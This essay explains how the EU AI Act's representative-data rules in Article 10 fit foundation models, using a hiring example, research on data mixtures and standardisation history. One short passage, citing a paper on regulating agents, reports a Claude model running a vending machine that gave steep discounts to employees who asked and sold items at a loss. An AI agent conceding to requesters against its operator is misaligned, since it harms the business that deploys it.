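# How representative-data requirements apply to foundation models trained for no single purpose

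## What representative data means and how EU law ties it to a purpose

Representative-data requirements require the developer of an AI system to train and test it on data that match the people, texts or situations the system will encounter. A prominent example is Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that grades AI systems by the risk of their uses. The Act's strictest product requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit. Such rules matter because a model learns from examples, and one trained on few CVs from older applicants may rank older applicants badly, even if nobody intended it.

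To apply a rule of this kind, somebody must know what the system is for, and with foundation models that is often not the case. Developers train a foundation model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, on broad data, and they or others can then adapt it to many tasks. In the first stage, pretraining, developers gather an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the fragment that comes next is the right answer. Fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand questions with good answers or one hospital's discharge letters. The pretraining corpus is fixed by then, and the same corpus may be used to build both a homework helper and a recruiter's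 assistant.

The Act distinguishes between a model, which is the trained component, and an AI system, which is the whole product people use, including its interface and instructions. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "general-purpose AI model", the Act's near-equivalent of a foundation model, as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. A downstream provider builds a system around a model, often someone else's. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems and does not contain the term "general-purpose".

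### Proportion and coverage

Statisticians argued over the word "representative" long before machine learning adopted it. In 1895 Anders Kiaer, who ran Norway's official statistics, told the International Statistical Institute that a survey of part of a population could give useful information about the whole, if the surveyor chose the part carefully enough to reflect the whole in miniature. He called this his "representative method", according to *The First Controversy*, a history on Statistics Canada's website. Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) quotes one who objected that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts".

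By 1979 the word "representative" had so many uses that the American statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote three papers about it, the last of which, *Representative Sampling, III* (1979), covered the statistical literature of the day. *A prediction approach to representative sampling* (Thomsen and Zhang, 2023) still cites the three papers for the origins of the term. Kruskal and Mosteller found that "representative" is sometimes no more than general praise for the data. Elsewhere it means that no selective force shaped the sample, that the sample is a typical case or a miniature of the population, or that it covers the population's variety. Chasalow and Levy, who reviewed this history with machine learning in mind, advise using the word sparingly because it "can rarely stand alone".

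Two of these senses matter most for training data. A dataset is representative by proportional match if each group has the same share of the data as of the target population, meaning the people, situations or texts the system will encounter in a given use. It is representative by coverage if it has enough examples of every group that matters for a model to learn about that group and for a tester to measure how well it learned. If a group's share of the target population is *p*, a proportional dataset of *n* entries contains about *pn* examples from that group. It therefore also covers the group only if *n* is at least *m/p*, where *m* is the number of examples that counts as enough. With *m* at 1,000, a proportional dataset needs 2,000 entries to cover a group that makes up half the population, and 50,000 to cover one that makes up 2 per cent.

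Below that size, a developer has to choose between keeping the proportions and having enough examples from the small group. If the developer keeps the proportions, the model may do worse on that group even though the sampling was flawless. Adding examples from the group makes the proportions inaccurate. Chasalow and Levy point out that researchers use "representation bias" for both problems, so fixing one kind of representation bias can introduce the other. They cite the "user-representative sets" of Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who are known for auditing face-analysis software. These sets contain an equal number of entries for every subgroup of users, which prioritizes coverage and deliberately departs from proportion unless the subgroups happen to be equally large.

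Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that a survey can meet both aims. A statistician may oversample a small group on purpose, provided each unit's chance of selection is known, and then correct the overall figures with weights. Neyman therefore preferred to speak of a representative *method* and left "representative sample" undefined. Oversampling and weighting also work for testing a model, but they are less straightforward in training, where the aim is a set of learned patterns and there is no single average to correct.

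Proportional match and coverage have meaning only once someone names the target population. This is easy to overlook because developers routinely set aside a random part of their data for testing. That part is a good sample of the data it came from, but it cannot show whether the whole dataset resembles the outside world. A dataset also cannot match its population in every respect at once, since the respects and their combinations are endless, so someone has to choose the variables. Some variables matter because they correlate with what the model predicts, and others because of their social or legal importance.

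Target populations also change over time. In the 1880s, American life insurers sold Black customers policies at the ordinary price that paid two thirds of the ordinary benefit, and defended this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other data. Their opponents argued that figures from so soon after slavery could not represent Black Americans' future in freedom, and that Black customers had a right to equal treatment whatever the figures showed. More careful sampling would not fix either of the two problems that Chasalow and Levy take from this episode. Data can go out of date, and data that are still accurate can be an unacceptable basis for a decision because they record an injustice.

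### The text of Article 10

Article 10 took its current form in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. The European Commission's *Article 10* page has the consolidated text. Paragraph 1 applies to high-risk systems whose development involves training a model on data, and it covers three kinds of dataset. Training data are used to fit the model's learnable parameters, validation data to tune the settings that training does not learn, and testing data to check the system independently before it goes on the market.

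Paragraph 2 obliges the provider to manage these datasets by practices "appropriate for the intended purpose", and lists eight matters, (a) to (h), that the practices must address. Paragraph 3 contains the test of representativeness. Judged by the intended purpose, the datasets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and they must have as few gaps and mistakes as the provider can manage (the Act's phrase is "to the best extent possible"). Their statistical properties must be appropriate, including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the provider means the system to be used. A provider may meet the test with a single dataset or with several taken together. Under paragraph 4 the datasets must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. Paragraph 6 deals with high-risk systems that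 involve no training of models, such as a scoring formula that an expert writes by hand. For those, the duties extend to the testing data only. (Lawyers disagree about a firm that builds on another company's model and trains nothing itself.)

In paragraph 3, "to the best extent possible" softens the demand for error-free and complete data, but grammatically it does not apply to "representative", which is qualified only by "sufficiently". The non-binding summary at the top of the Commission's page omits both qualifiers, and under it the data must be "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The summary also extends the requirements to all datasets in high-risk systems, including systems developed without model training, for which paragraph 6 limits the requirements to testing data. Both differences make the law look stricter than it is.

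Article 10 gives no figure for what counts as sufficient, and Article 3 does not define "representative". The phrase about groups of persons leans towards coverage, while "appropriate statistical properties" could equally mean proportion. Paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 of Article 10 all tie the requirements to the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use for which the provider intends an AI system, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation.

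The provider therefore defines its own target population, partly through its advertising. A company that markets a tool for "any job, anywhere" widens the population against which an inspector will judge its data. The Act's definition of intended purpose covers AI systems and has no counterpart for models. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately, but the test in Article 10(3) refers only to the intended purpose.

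### One classifier, one country

The requirement is easiest to follow when the system's purpose, data and users are known in advance. Suppose a retail company in Portugal wants software to rank applications for its shop and office jobs. It has kept 50,000 applications from the past five years, with a record of whom its recruiters invited to interview. It trains its own classifier on them from scratch, and recruiters will read new applications in order of score. The company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it into service for its own use. Hiring is a high-risk use.

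Its documentation begins by stating the purpose, which is to rank applications for shop and office jobs at this company in Portugal, as an aid to recruiters who see the whole list. That purpose defines the target population as the people who will apply for those jobs while the system is running. The company can then compile a file covering the eight practices of Article 10(2).

| Article 10(2) | What the company could put on file |
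|---|---|
| (a) design choices | Why the system ranks and does not reject; which parts of a CV it reads, and why it skips names and photographs |
| (b) collection, origin and original purpose | An export log from the recruitment database, with the privacy notice that applicants saw when they applied |
| (c) preparation | The script that removes duplicates and reads scanned CVs; the written rules for labelling |
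| (d) assumptions about what the data measure | A reasoned statement of why "invited to interview" can stand for "suitable" |
| (e) availability, quantity, suitability | Counts of applications by year, type of job, region and age band |
| (f) examination for bias | Invitation rates and error rates for each group the company can identify |
| (g) measures against bias | Fresh labels from recruiters who cannot see names or ages, with error rates before and after |
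| (h) gaps and how to fill them | A list of thin spots in the data, with a remedy or a limit on use for each |

Most rows are ordinary record-keeping, but a few are harder than they look. Point (b) is difficult because applicants submitted their CVs to get a job and the company now wants to train software with them, which also raises a question of data-protection law. Point (d) is the most serious. The labels record what recruiters did, so if recruiters used to pass over women returning from parental leave, the classifier will learn to do the same, and a perfectly proportional sample of past applications will make it reproduce that pattern more faithfully. Point (f) singles out cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. That happens here because the ranking affects whom the recruiters invite, and the invitations become the labels for next year's training.

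The company needs numbers to show that its data meet Article 10(3). Relevance is easy to show because the data are real applications for the same jobs. To measure errors, the company can check a few hundred randomly chosen records against the original CVs and report how many were wrong. To assess completeness, it can list missing fields and missing kinds of job. To show a proportional match, it can compare the 50,000 applications by region, type of job, sex and age with those from the last six months, the nearest thing it has to future applicants. It should compare the data with people who apply rather than with the national workforce, which is a different population, although a company about to advertise to new groups should expect its applicants to change.

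Suppose applicants over 55 make up 2 per cent of the total, or 1,000 people in five years, and a quarter of applicants in every age band are suitable. The company sets aside a random tenth of its data for testing, which gives 5,000 applications with the age bands in exact proportion. Of these, 100 come from people over 55, and 25 of those are suitable. In the test, the classifier places 80 per cent of suitable applicants in each age band near the top of the list. The margin of error on a rate *r* measured on *k* people is roughly twice the square root of *r*(1 − *r*)/*k*. For the younger group, *k* is 1,225 and the margin is about 2 percentage points. For the older group, *k* is 25 and the margin is 16 points, so the true rate might be 65 per cent and the test would have a fair chance of failing to show this.

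A margin of 4 points would require 400 suitable applicants over 55, and so 1,600 applications from that age group, but the company has received only 1,000. Putting all of them in the test set would give a margin of about 5 points but leave none for training. A defensible compromise might put 400 in the test set and leave 600 for training, which gives a margin of 8 points. Older people would then make up 8 per cent of the test set instead of a proportional 2 per cent, so when the company calculates overall accuracy, it counts each of their records as a quarter and scales the others up slightly, a method known as Neyman's weighting. Under the last sentence of Article 10(3), datasets may meet the standard in combination, so the company can pair a roughly proportional training set with a test set built for coverage.

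Nobody can tell from the text whether an inspector would accept 8 points as "sufficiently representative". The company can still make a respectable argument by showing the calculation, recording the shortage of older applicants under point (h), and committing to a new test when another few hundred have applied. It could also narrow the stated purpose, for example by not using the ranking for vacancies that attract many older applicants.

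Article 10(4) also requires the data to take account of the setting in which the classifier will be used, and some of the evidence for this is descriptive. The classifier is for use in Portugal, so the file should show how it handles foreign diplomas, an obvious weak spot. The context includes the labour market, and applications from a year of high unemployment may differ from those sent when shops cannot find staff. Behaviour changes if applicants learn to paste the wording of the advertisement into their CVs. Function depends on how recruiters use the list, since the same errors do more harm when recruiters read only the top twenty names. If the company later opens shops in Spain and wants to use the classifier there, the target population is new and the company has to redo the file.

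If the company had written a points formula by hand, with set points for each year of experience and for a certificate, paragraph 6 would have exempted it from the requirements for training data. It would still have needed the 5,000 test applications and would have had the same problem with the over-55s.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

Age is in the CVs, or a recruiter can work it out from them. Ethnic origin usually is not, and the company cannot check its error rates for ethnic bias without knowing who belongs to which group. EU data-protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions. Until 2026, Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems use such data, exceptionally, to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, whose first paragraph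 keeps the permission for these providers. They may use the data only as far as "strictly necessary", and they must follow the ordinary data-protection rules and meet all six conditions, (a) to (f).

Condition (a) requires that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. The Portuguese company would therefore first have to try something like paired CVs, identical apart from details that suggest a different origin, such as club memberships or languages spoken, and see whether the scores differ. If the pairs leave real doubt, because invented CVs miss the ways in which real ones differ, it could ask applicants to state their origin voluntarily. Condition (b) would then require it to limit re-use of the answers technically and protect them with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonyms. Condition (c) requires strict access controls, documentation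 of access and a duty of confidentiality on authorised staff. Condition (d) bars any other party from receiving or accessing the data, which on a plain reading rules out sending them to an outside auditor. Condition (e) requires the company to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so a repeat test two years later may need a new round of questions. Condition (f) requires a written record of why other data would not have been enough.

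The second paragraph of Article 4a makes the larger change, extending the same permission, on the same conditions, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. A developer of a foundation model may therefore process sensitive data to look for bias, if doing so is strictly necessary and the bias is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The paragraph expressly creates no obligation to do so. In their recital, the legislators argue that harmful bias can also arise outside high-risk systems, for example in tools that score applications for public permits. When the EU's data-protection authorities commented on the proposal in January 2026, they wanted the processing kept strictly necessary, with a clearly drawn scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. Both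 paragraphs of the final text include the words "strictly necessary".

### Standards and dates

The European Parliament and Council adopted the amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 8 July 2026, according to the Official Journal, where EU law is formally published. The text appeared there on 24 July and came into force on 27 July. A briefing from the Parliament's research service, *AI Act*, gives 29 May 2026 as the date of adoption. That cannot be right, because a footnote in the Journal dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June.

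The amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 10. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Portuguese company therefore has about a year left. The legislators state in the regulation that one reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late.

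Those standards might set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". Under the Act, a provider is presumed to comply if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and published in the Official Journal. The Commission made its request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose joint committee on AI is known as JTC 21. One of the drafts, prEN 18284, concerns the quality of datasets. Its project entry, *Artificial Intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, lists metrics and methods for assessing the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of training, validation and test data. The entry gives a start date of 5 September 2024, less than eight months before the Commission's original deadline of April 2025.

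A companion draft, prEN 18283, deals with bias. James Davenport of the University of Bath, convenor of the working group responsible, described both drafts in slides from June 2025 (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). The dataset standard covers the stages from planning and raw data through annotation to release, maintenance and retirement, and requires testing data to be independent in meaning from the rest. The bias standard covers how bias shows up, how to assess it in datasets, and how to reduce it or its effects. The heading "Measures of bias" is marked "help welcomed". The group had not addressed the permission to use sensitive data, partly because it is a permission and not a requirement, and partly because nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

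As of October 2026, according to the European Parliament, CEN and CENELEC had published only the standard on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its work. They had missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025, and the remaining standards, including the two on data, were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. An international series, ISO/IEC 5259, covers data quality in analytics and machine learning, and its second part includes measures of representativeness. A company can draw on the series, but this gives it no presumption of compliance.

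Outsiders cannot easily follow the drafting. Ongoing projects are confidential, according to the *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), and anyone who wants details has to ask a national standards body. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society, Euronews (2025) reported. When the Observatory asked the Commission for papers, officials answered that they did not receive the committee's agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

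Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), decided on 25 November 2026, she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But standards like these will play a key part in carrying out the law, and she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more open. She also suggested ways to do so.

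## Why a model with open-ended uses has no single representative corpus

The Portuguese retailer could identify the people its classifier would be used on because the classifier had only one use. The developer of a foundation model has to choose the pretraining corpus before anyone knows whether the model will be used to rank CVs, explain fractions to eleven-year-olds or draft discharge letters, and each of these uses has its own target population.

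A corpus is representative for a use if it either proportionally matches or covers that use's target population. Proportional match requires each group's share of the corpus to equal its share of the target population. If the target populations of two uses differ in even one group's share, one corpus cannot match both, because that group would need two different shares of the same corpus.

Article 10 requires only "sufficiently" representative data, but a compromise between two uses can still be far from representative of either. Suppose two groups make up 95 and 5 per cent of the users in use A, and 20 and 80 per cent in use B. A corpus halfway between them, split 57.5 to 42.5, differs from each by 37.5 percentage points. An inspector who accepted a gap that wide would also have to accept a corpus split 87.5 to 12.5 for an evenly split population, and the requirement would exclude very little.

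Coverage is an easier standard to meet, because a large enough corpus can hold enough examples of every group for many uses at once. But the relevant groups depend on the use, so nobody can list them while the uses are unknown. A recruiter needs groups defined by age and type of job, a hospital by illness and department, and a teacher by school year and curriculum.

### How a group's error depends on the data

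None of this would matter much if the composition of the data made little difference to a model's errors. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled the error on a group as a sum of three parts:

error ≈ σ²/(n_g)^p + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and *n* is the number from all groups. The constant σ² is the size of the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce, and the exponent *p* sets how fast they reduce it. (In the previous section *p* was a group's share of the population, which is γ here.) The constant τ² and the exponent *q* do the same for the part that examples from any group can reduce. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data the developer collects. The values of σ, τ and δ may differ between groups, and the formula holds only once a group has some minimum number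 of examples.

In the formula, τ is zero if a developer trains a separate model for each group, because examples from other groups then don't help. If group membership has no bearing on the task, σ is zero and only the total number of examples matters. Most cases lie in between. For instance, in a model that predicts income from years of schooling, all the examples may help to estimate how much a year of schooling adds, but only a group's own examples show that group's baseline income.

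The average error in a use is each group's error multiplied by its share γ, summed over the groups. Rolf and colleagues derived the split of a fixed number of examples that minimizes this average. Each group's share of the data should be proportional to (γσ²) raised to the power 1/(*p* + 1). Since that power is less than one, it narrows the differences between large and small groups. If σ is the same for all groups, any group with no more than an average share of the population should get at least its proportional share of the data, because an extra thousand examples reduce the error far more for a group that has few than for one that has many. The best split doesn't depend on *n* or τ, so shared learning across groups lowers every group's error without changing the best split.

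### Two uses and a million documents

An invented example shows the size of the effect. A developer can include one million documents, split between a country's standard language and a regional dialect. Use A is a chatbot for the national tax office, where 95 per cent of questions are in the standard language and 5 per cent in dialect. Use B is a chatbot for clinics in the region, where 20 per cent are in the standard language and 80 per cent in dialect. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses only the first term of the formula, with σ² = 10 and *p* = ½ for both groups, so the error rate is 10/√n_g.

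A corpus proportional to A has 950,000 standard documents and 50,000 in dialect. The error is 10/√950,000, or 1.03 per cent, on standard questions and 10/√50,000, or 4.47 per cent, on dialect questions. The tax office's average error is 0.95 × 1.03 + 0.05 × 4.47, or 1.20 per cent, and the clinics' is 0.20 × 1.03 + 0.80 × 4.47, or 3.78 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for four other splits.

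| Corpus (standard/dialect) | Error, standard | Error, dialect | Average in A | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5, proportional to A | 1.03% | 4.47% | 1.20% | 3.78% |
| 88/12, best for A | 1.07% | 2.89% | 1.16% | 2.52% |
| 50/50 | 1.41% | 1.41% | 1.41% | 1.41% |
| 28/72, best for B | 1.89% | 1.18% | 1.85% | 1.32% |
| 20/80, proportional to B | 2.24% | 1.12% | 2.18% | 1.34% |

The clinics' error is nearly three times as high with the corpus that matches the tax office as with one that matches the clinics. The tax office also does badly with the clinics' corpus, though its error rises by a smaller factor.

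A corpus that matches the proportions of a use is not optimal even for that use. With *p* = ½ the power in the formula is ⅔, and raising 0.95 and 0.05 to that power gives 0.966 and 0.136, which rescale to about 88 per cent standard and 12 per cent dialect. Moving 70,000 documents from standard to dialect raises the error on standard questions by only 0.04 points and lowers the error on dialect questions by 1.58 points. So a tax office that wanted as few wrong answers as possible would choose a corpus that fails a strict test of proportion.

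*Representation Matters* fits the formula to five real datasets, and the results partly match the example. For pictures of animals and vehicles, the exponents were 0.47 and 0.54 and the total amount of data contributed almost nothing, which is close to the assumptions above. For book reviews, online students and census incomes, a group's own examples mattered less and the total mattered more. The exponents also differed between groups, so the simple rule for the best split no longer strictly applies. Giving extra weight to examples from a scarce group during training helped the image models, but less than starting with a well-composed dataset, and it made the predictions of book ratings worse.

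Rolf and colleagues also tried using the formula to plan data collection. From each of ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews, half of history books and half of fantasy, they estimated the best mix for a new set of 40,000 reviews. The recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82 per cent. This experiment involved one known task and two groups, whereas a foundation model has neither a known task nor an agreed list of groups.

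### A corpus of everything

A web corpus is still a sample, though a developer might object that it is so big that every population is in there somewhere. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) answers a similar claim about benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare models. It compares them to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Grover visits and finds arbitrary rooms, including one for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

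Raji and colleagues criticised the treatment of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tests, as measures of general ability. They argued that every dataset is finite, that somebody chose its categories, and that its contents come from particular places and times. In 2011, 45 per cent of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and roughly 1 per cent each from China and India. If its makers had searched in Hindi instead of English, its pictures of weddings and spices would have looked very different. Adding more data does not remove these limits, and Raji and colleagues concluded that neutral and universal datasets do not exist.

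The museum argument applies only in part to training data. A gap in a benchmark makes its score misleading because people read the score as a measure of ability. But a model may learn from its training corpus how to handle situations that the corpus does not contain. The argument therefore refutes the claim that a corpus represents everything, but it does not establish how badly a model will do on whatever is missing.

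When a model has no known purpose, lawmakers have three remaining options. They could require the corpus to represent every foreseeable use, to represent the population of some territory, or to contain a minimum amount of data for each group.

### Representing every foreseeable use

Suppose the developer in the example foresees both chatbots and wants one corpus for both. If the two uses count equally, the combined population is 57.5 per cent standard and 42.5 per cent dialect, and the best split is about 55/45. If the developer counts users instead, and the tax office has nine times as many as the clinics, the best split is about 79/21. The clinics' error is 1.46 per cent with the first split and 1.97 per cent with the second. Someone has to choose the list of uses and decide how much each one counts.

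Researchers who optimise the mix of languages in training data include in their equations a choice about how much each language matters. In *Exploring Polyglot Harmony*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for the mix that minimises a weighted sum of a model's losses, which measure how badly it predicts text in each language. The developer sets each language's weight to suit the application. The researchers trained more than 300 models to learn how languages affect one another, and could then calculate a good mix, but only after someone had supplied the weights. They also warn that the best proportions for a billion tokens (the word fragments in which developers count text) may be wrong for four trillion.

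*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows how the choice of target tasks affects a model's results. The models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on web documents picked to resemble the examples in a chosen benchmark. A model trained on documents resembling MMLU, a set of exam questions, scored 53.0 per cent on MMLU and 50.8 on HellaSwag, which tests the choice of a sensible next sentence. A model trained on documents resembling HellaSwag scored 28.7 on MMLU and 61.5 on HellaSwag. Targeting ten benchmarks at once gave 48.9 and 59.9, which are respectable scores but not the best on either test.

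Longer training runs also included a set of 39 other benchmarks. Data chosen for the original ten produced the highest average on those ten, 66.5 per cent, but only 44.2 on the other 39. Data chosen for the 39 produced scores of 46.4 on them and 65.0 on the ten, slightly ahead of a standard quality filter at 64.8. Choosing data for a broad and varied list of uses therefore helps somewhat with uses that are not on it. A developer who does not know how customers will use a model could reasonably start with such a list, though a legal duty to represent "foreseeable uses" would still require somebody to list those uses.

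The list would also go out of date. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act tacitly assumes people can set meaningful bounds on a system when it is deployed. That assumption is harder to defend for agents, which pursue goals through long sequences of actions with little supervision. The paper opens with the example of an office vending machine that Anthropic had its Claude model run. Claude found products and set prices, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and sold novelty metal cubes at a loss. A list of foreseeable uses drawn up before pretraining would be unlikely to include this.

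### Representing a territory

A legislator could avoid the question of how a model will be used by requiring its corpus to represent the people of a country or of the European Union. This looks like the easiest substitute to check because official statistics supply population figures, but the legislator would still have to choose the territory, date and characteristics to match, and what to count. Because some people post online every day and others never write, a corpus in which each group's share of the documents matches its share of the population may be far from proportional when the writers are counted instead.

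The population of a territory also differs from the population relevant to a particular use, just as the retailer's applicants differed from the national workforce. If 95 per cent of the country in the example speak the standard language, a corpus that represents the territory is proportional to A, and the regional clinics get their 3.78 per cent.

Some developers have built models for a region anyway. *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) describes language models made "in the Arab world for the Arab world". The team collected more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic and added 1.6 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code, so Arabic makes up little more than a quarter of the total. It included regional dialects as well as Modern Standard Arabic, and in later training it emphasised poetry, religion, cuisine and dream interpretation. Population statistics could not have determined this mixture,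 which depended on the team's judgement of what a model for Arabic speakers should be good at.

Evidence from Korea suggests that emphasizing a language in the training data can improve a model's performance in that language. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) tests models on factual questions in Korean. A Korean model with 14 billion parameters scored 32.6, while Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, scored 15.7. The authors suspect that the Korean developers used a larger share of Korean text, but they present this as a hypothesis because companies rarely disclose their training mixtures.

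Naming a country or language does not settle which texts a corpus should include. Models often do better on the standard form of a language than on its regional varieties, and *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports that this "dialect gap" persists in large multilingual models. The paper also reports that when existing models were trained further on texts from Québec, the composition of the texts mattered more than their volume, with literary texts contributing most. A law requiring "enough French" would leave open whether Québec's French counted and which kinds of text from Québec to include.

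### A minimum for every group

A minimum-coverage rule requires a developer to know less about future uses than the alternatives do. In the example, keeping the error on a group at or below 2 per cent takes (10/0.02)², or 250,000, documents from that group. A corpus with 250,000 documents from each group keeps the average error at or below 2 per cent in every use that involves only those groups, whatever their proportions, so the developer does not have to predict the proportions. An even split makes the smallest group as large as possible and gives an error of 1.41 per cent in both uses, which is modestly higher than each use would have with its own best corpus.

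Someone still has to choose the groups and the threshold, and any group they don't think to include gets no protection. One million documents are enough for only four groups at that threshold, so adding a fifth would force the developer to lower the threshold or buy more data.

Multilingual training offers some support for thinking in terms of minimums. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the amount of English. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, so that more English meant less of the other languages, the average loss on those languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40 per cent and then got worse. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, they saw no harm even with English at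 60 per cent. The amount of non-English text mattered much more than its share. Rolf and colleagues found a similar pattern in their animal and vehicle data, where the average error rose sharply when animals made up less than a tenth of the data or more than eight tenths, and changed little in between.

But Foroutan and colleagues say their result holds only if each language has a "sufficient" number of tokens. A rule would have to turn "sufficient" into a number, and developers may not be able to reach that number with good text. The group also trained models on up to 400 languages, some with languages in the proportions found on the web and others with the shares of the smaller languages raised, always keeping English at 40 per cent. The models with raised shares scored about 6 to 7 points lower on English tests, partly because related languages such as German and French had lost data.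 Performance on the other languages also fell as the number of languages grew, which the group attributed to noisy text from the smallest ones. A developer who meets a minimum by repeating poor text can therefore make the model worse for others.

A fixed amount of data also does not guarantee a fixed level of performance. Guo and colleagues kept Arabic at 10 per cent of the data in a five-language model and changed the proportions of the other four languages. The model's performance in Arabic changed substantially.

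### Scale and transfer

This problem may be less serious than it appears. Developers of foundation models use far more than a million documents, and what a model learns from one language or task often helps with another. If the effects of scale and transfer are strong enough, the composition of the corpus may matter much less than legislators assumed when they wrote Article 10.

Increasing the corpus from one million to 100 million documents cuts every error in the table to a tenth. The clinics' error falls from 3.78 to 0.38 per cent with the tax office's corpus, and from 1.34 to 0.13 per cent with their own. The ratio between the two is unchanged, but the gap shrinks from 2.4 points to about a quarter of a point, which is too small to matter for many purposes. Transfer corresponds to the second term of Rolf's formula. The split matters less when data from any group can reduce more of the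 error, and if σ is zero for every group, all splits are equally good.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* analyses more than 500 models and finds that larger models need less selective data. The smaller models did best on the 3 per cent of documents closest to the target tasks, while the largest did best on around 30 per cent. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) summarise the quality of a corpus in a single number between 0 and 1, with no reference to particular groups or uses. They found that models tolerated moderate corruption of their training text, but they produced the corruption by adding random noise across the whole corpus, which is a different defect from a missing dialect. They define a score of 1 as "fully clean and representative data", which takes representativeness for granted.

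*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), the largest public measurement of transfer between languages, found mixed results. It reports 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. To score a pair of languages, the researchers trained a model half on each and counted how many tokens it needed to match a model trained on only one of them. A score of zero meant that it needed exactly twice as many tokens, so the other language had contributed nothing. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest.

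English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but Urdu and Pashto showed significant interference with every other language considered. Scores averaged −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. The fact that one language helped another did not predict help in the other direction. Larger models handled many languages better. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer could serve four times as many languages without loss of quality by making the model 1.4 times as large and the corpus 2.7 times as large, so each language would need about a third less text.

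Guo and colleagues found that transfer between languages weakens as the total amount of data grows, at least between 5 and 100 billion tokens. A language with little text in a very large corpus may thus get less help from other languages than small experiments suggest. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) trained small models on English text machine-translated into Indonesian and Tamil. After some further training on native text, these models often beat models trained on native text alone, but tasks that depend on cultural nuance, such as detecting toxic comments, still needed more native data.

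The same unevenness appears with groups of people. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on eleven versions of each dataset, all the same size, in which a group's share rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Their chest X-ray model was as accurate for older patients when fine-tuned on none of their images as when fine-tuned only on theirs. Their skin lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source when fine-tuned on none from that source. The usual explanations, such as a group's scarcity in the earlier training data, did not predict which groups would be sensitive to their share of the fine-tuning data.

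The distance between the groups in the pretrained model's internal representations was a better predictor. Where two groups overlapped, the balance between them hardly mattered. Alloula and colleagues tested only the fine-tuning of classifiers, so the result may not hold for pretraining a large language model. If it does, an inspector who counts records might order a hospital to collect X-rays it does not need and overlook that an important source of skin images is missing.

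Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Foroutan and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far smaller than the leading ones, and transfer may be stronger in larger models. Results on large models are hard to interpret because corpora differ in several ways at once. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) points out that web-scale studies agree that quality and composition matter, but that the effect of the corpus is confounded with choices about filtering, mixing and scale.

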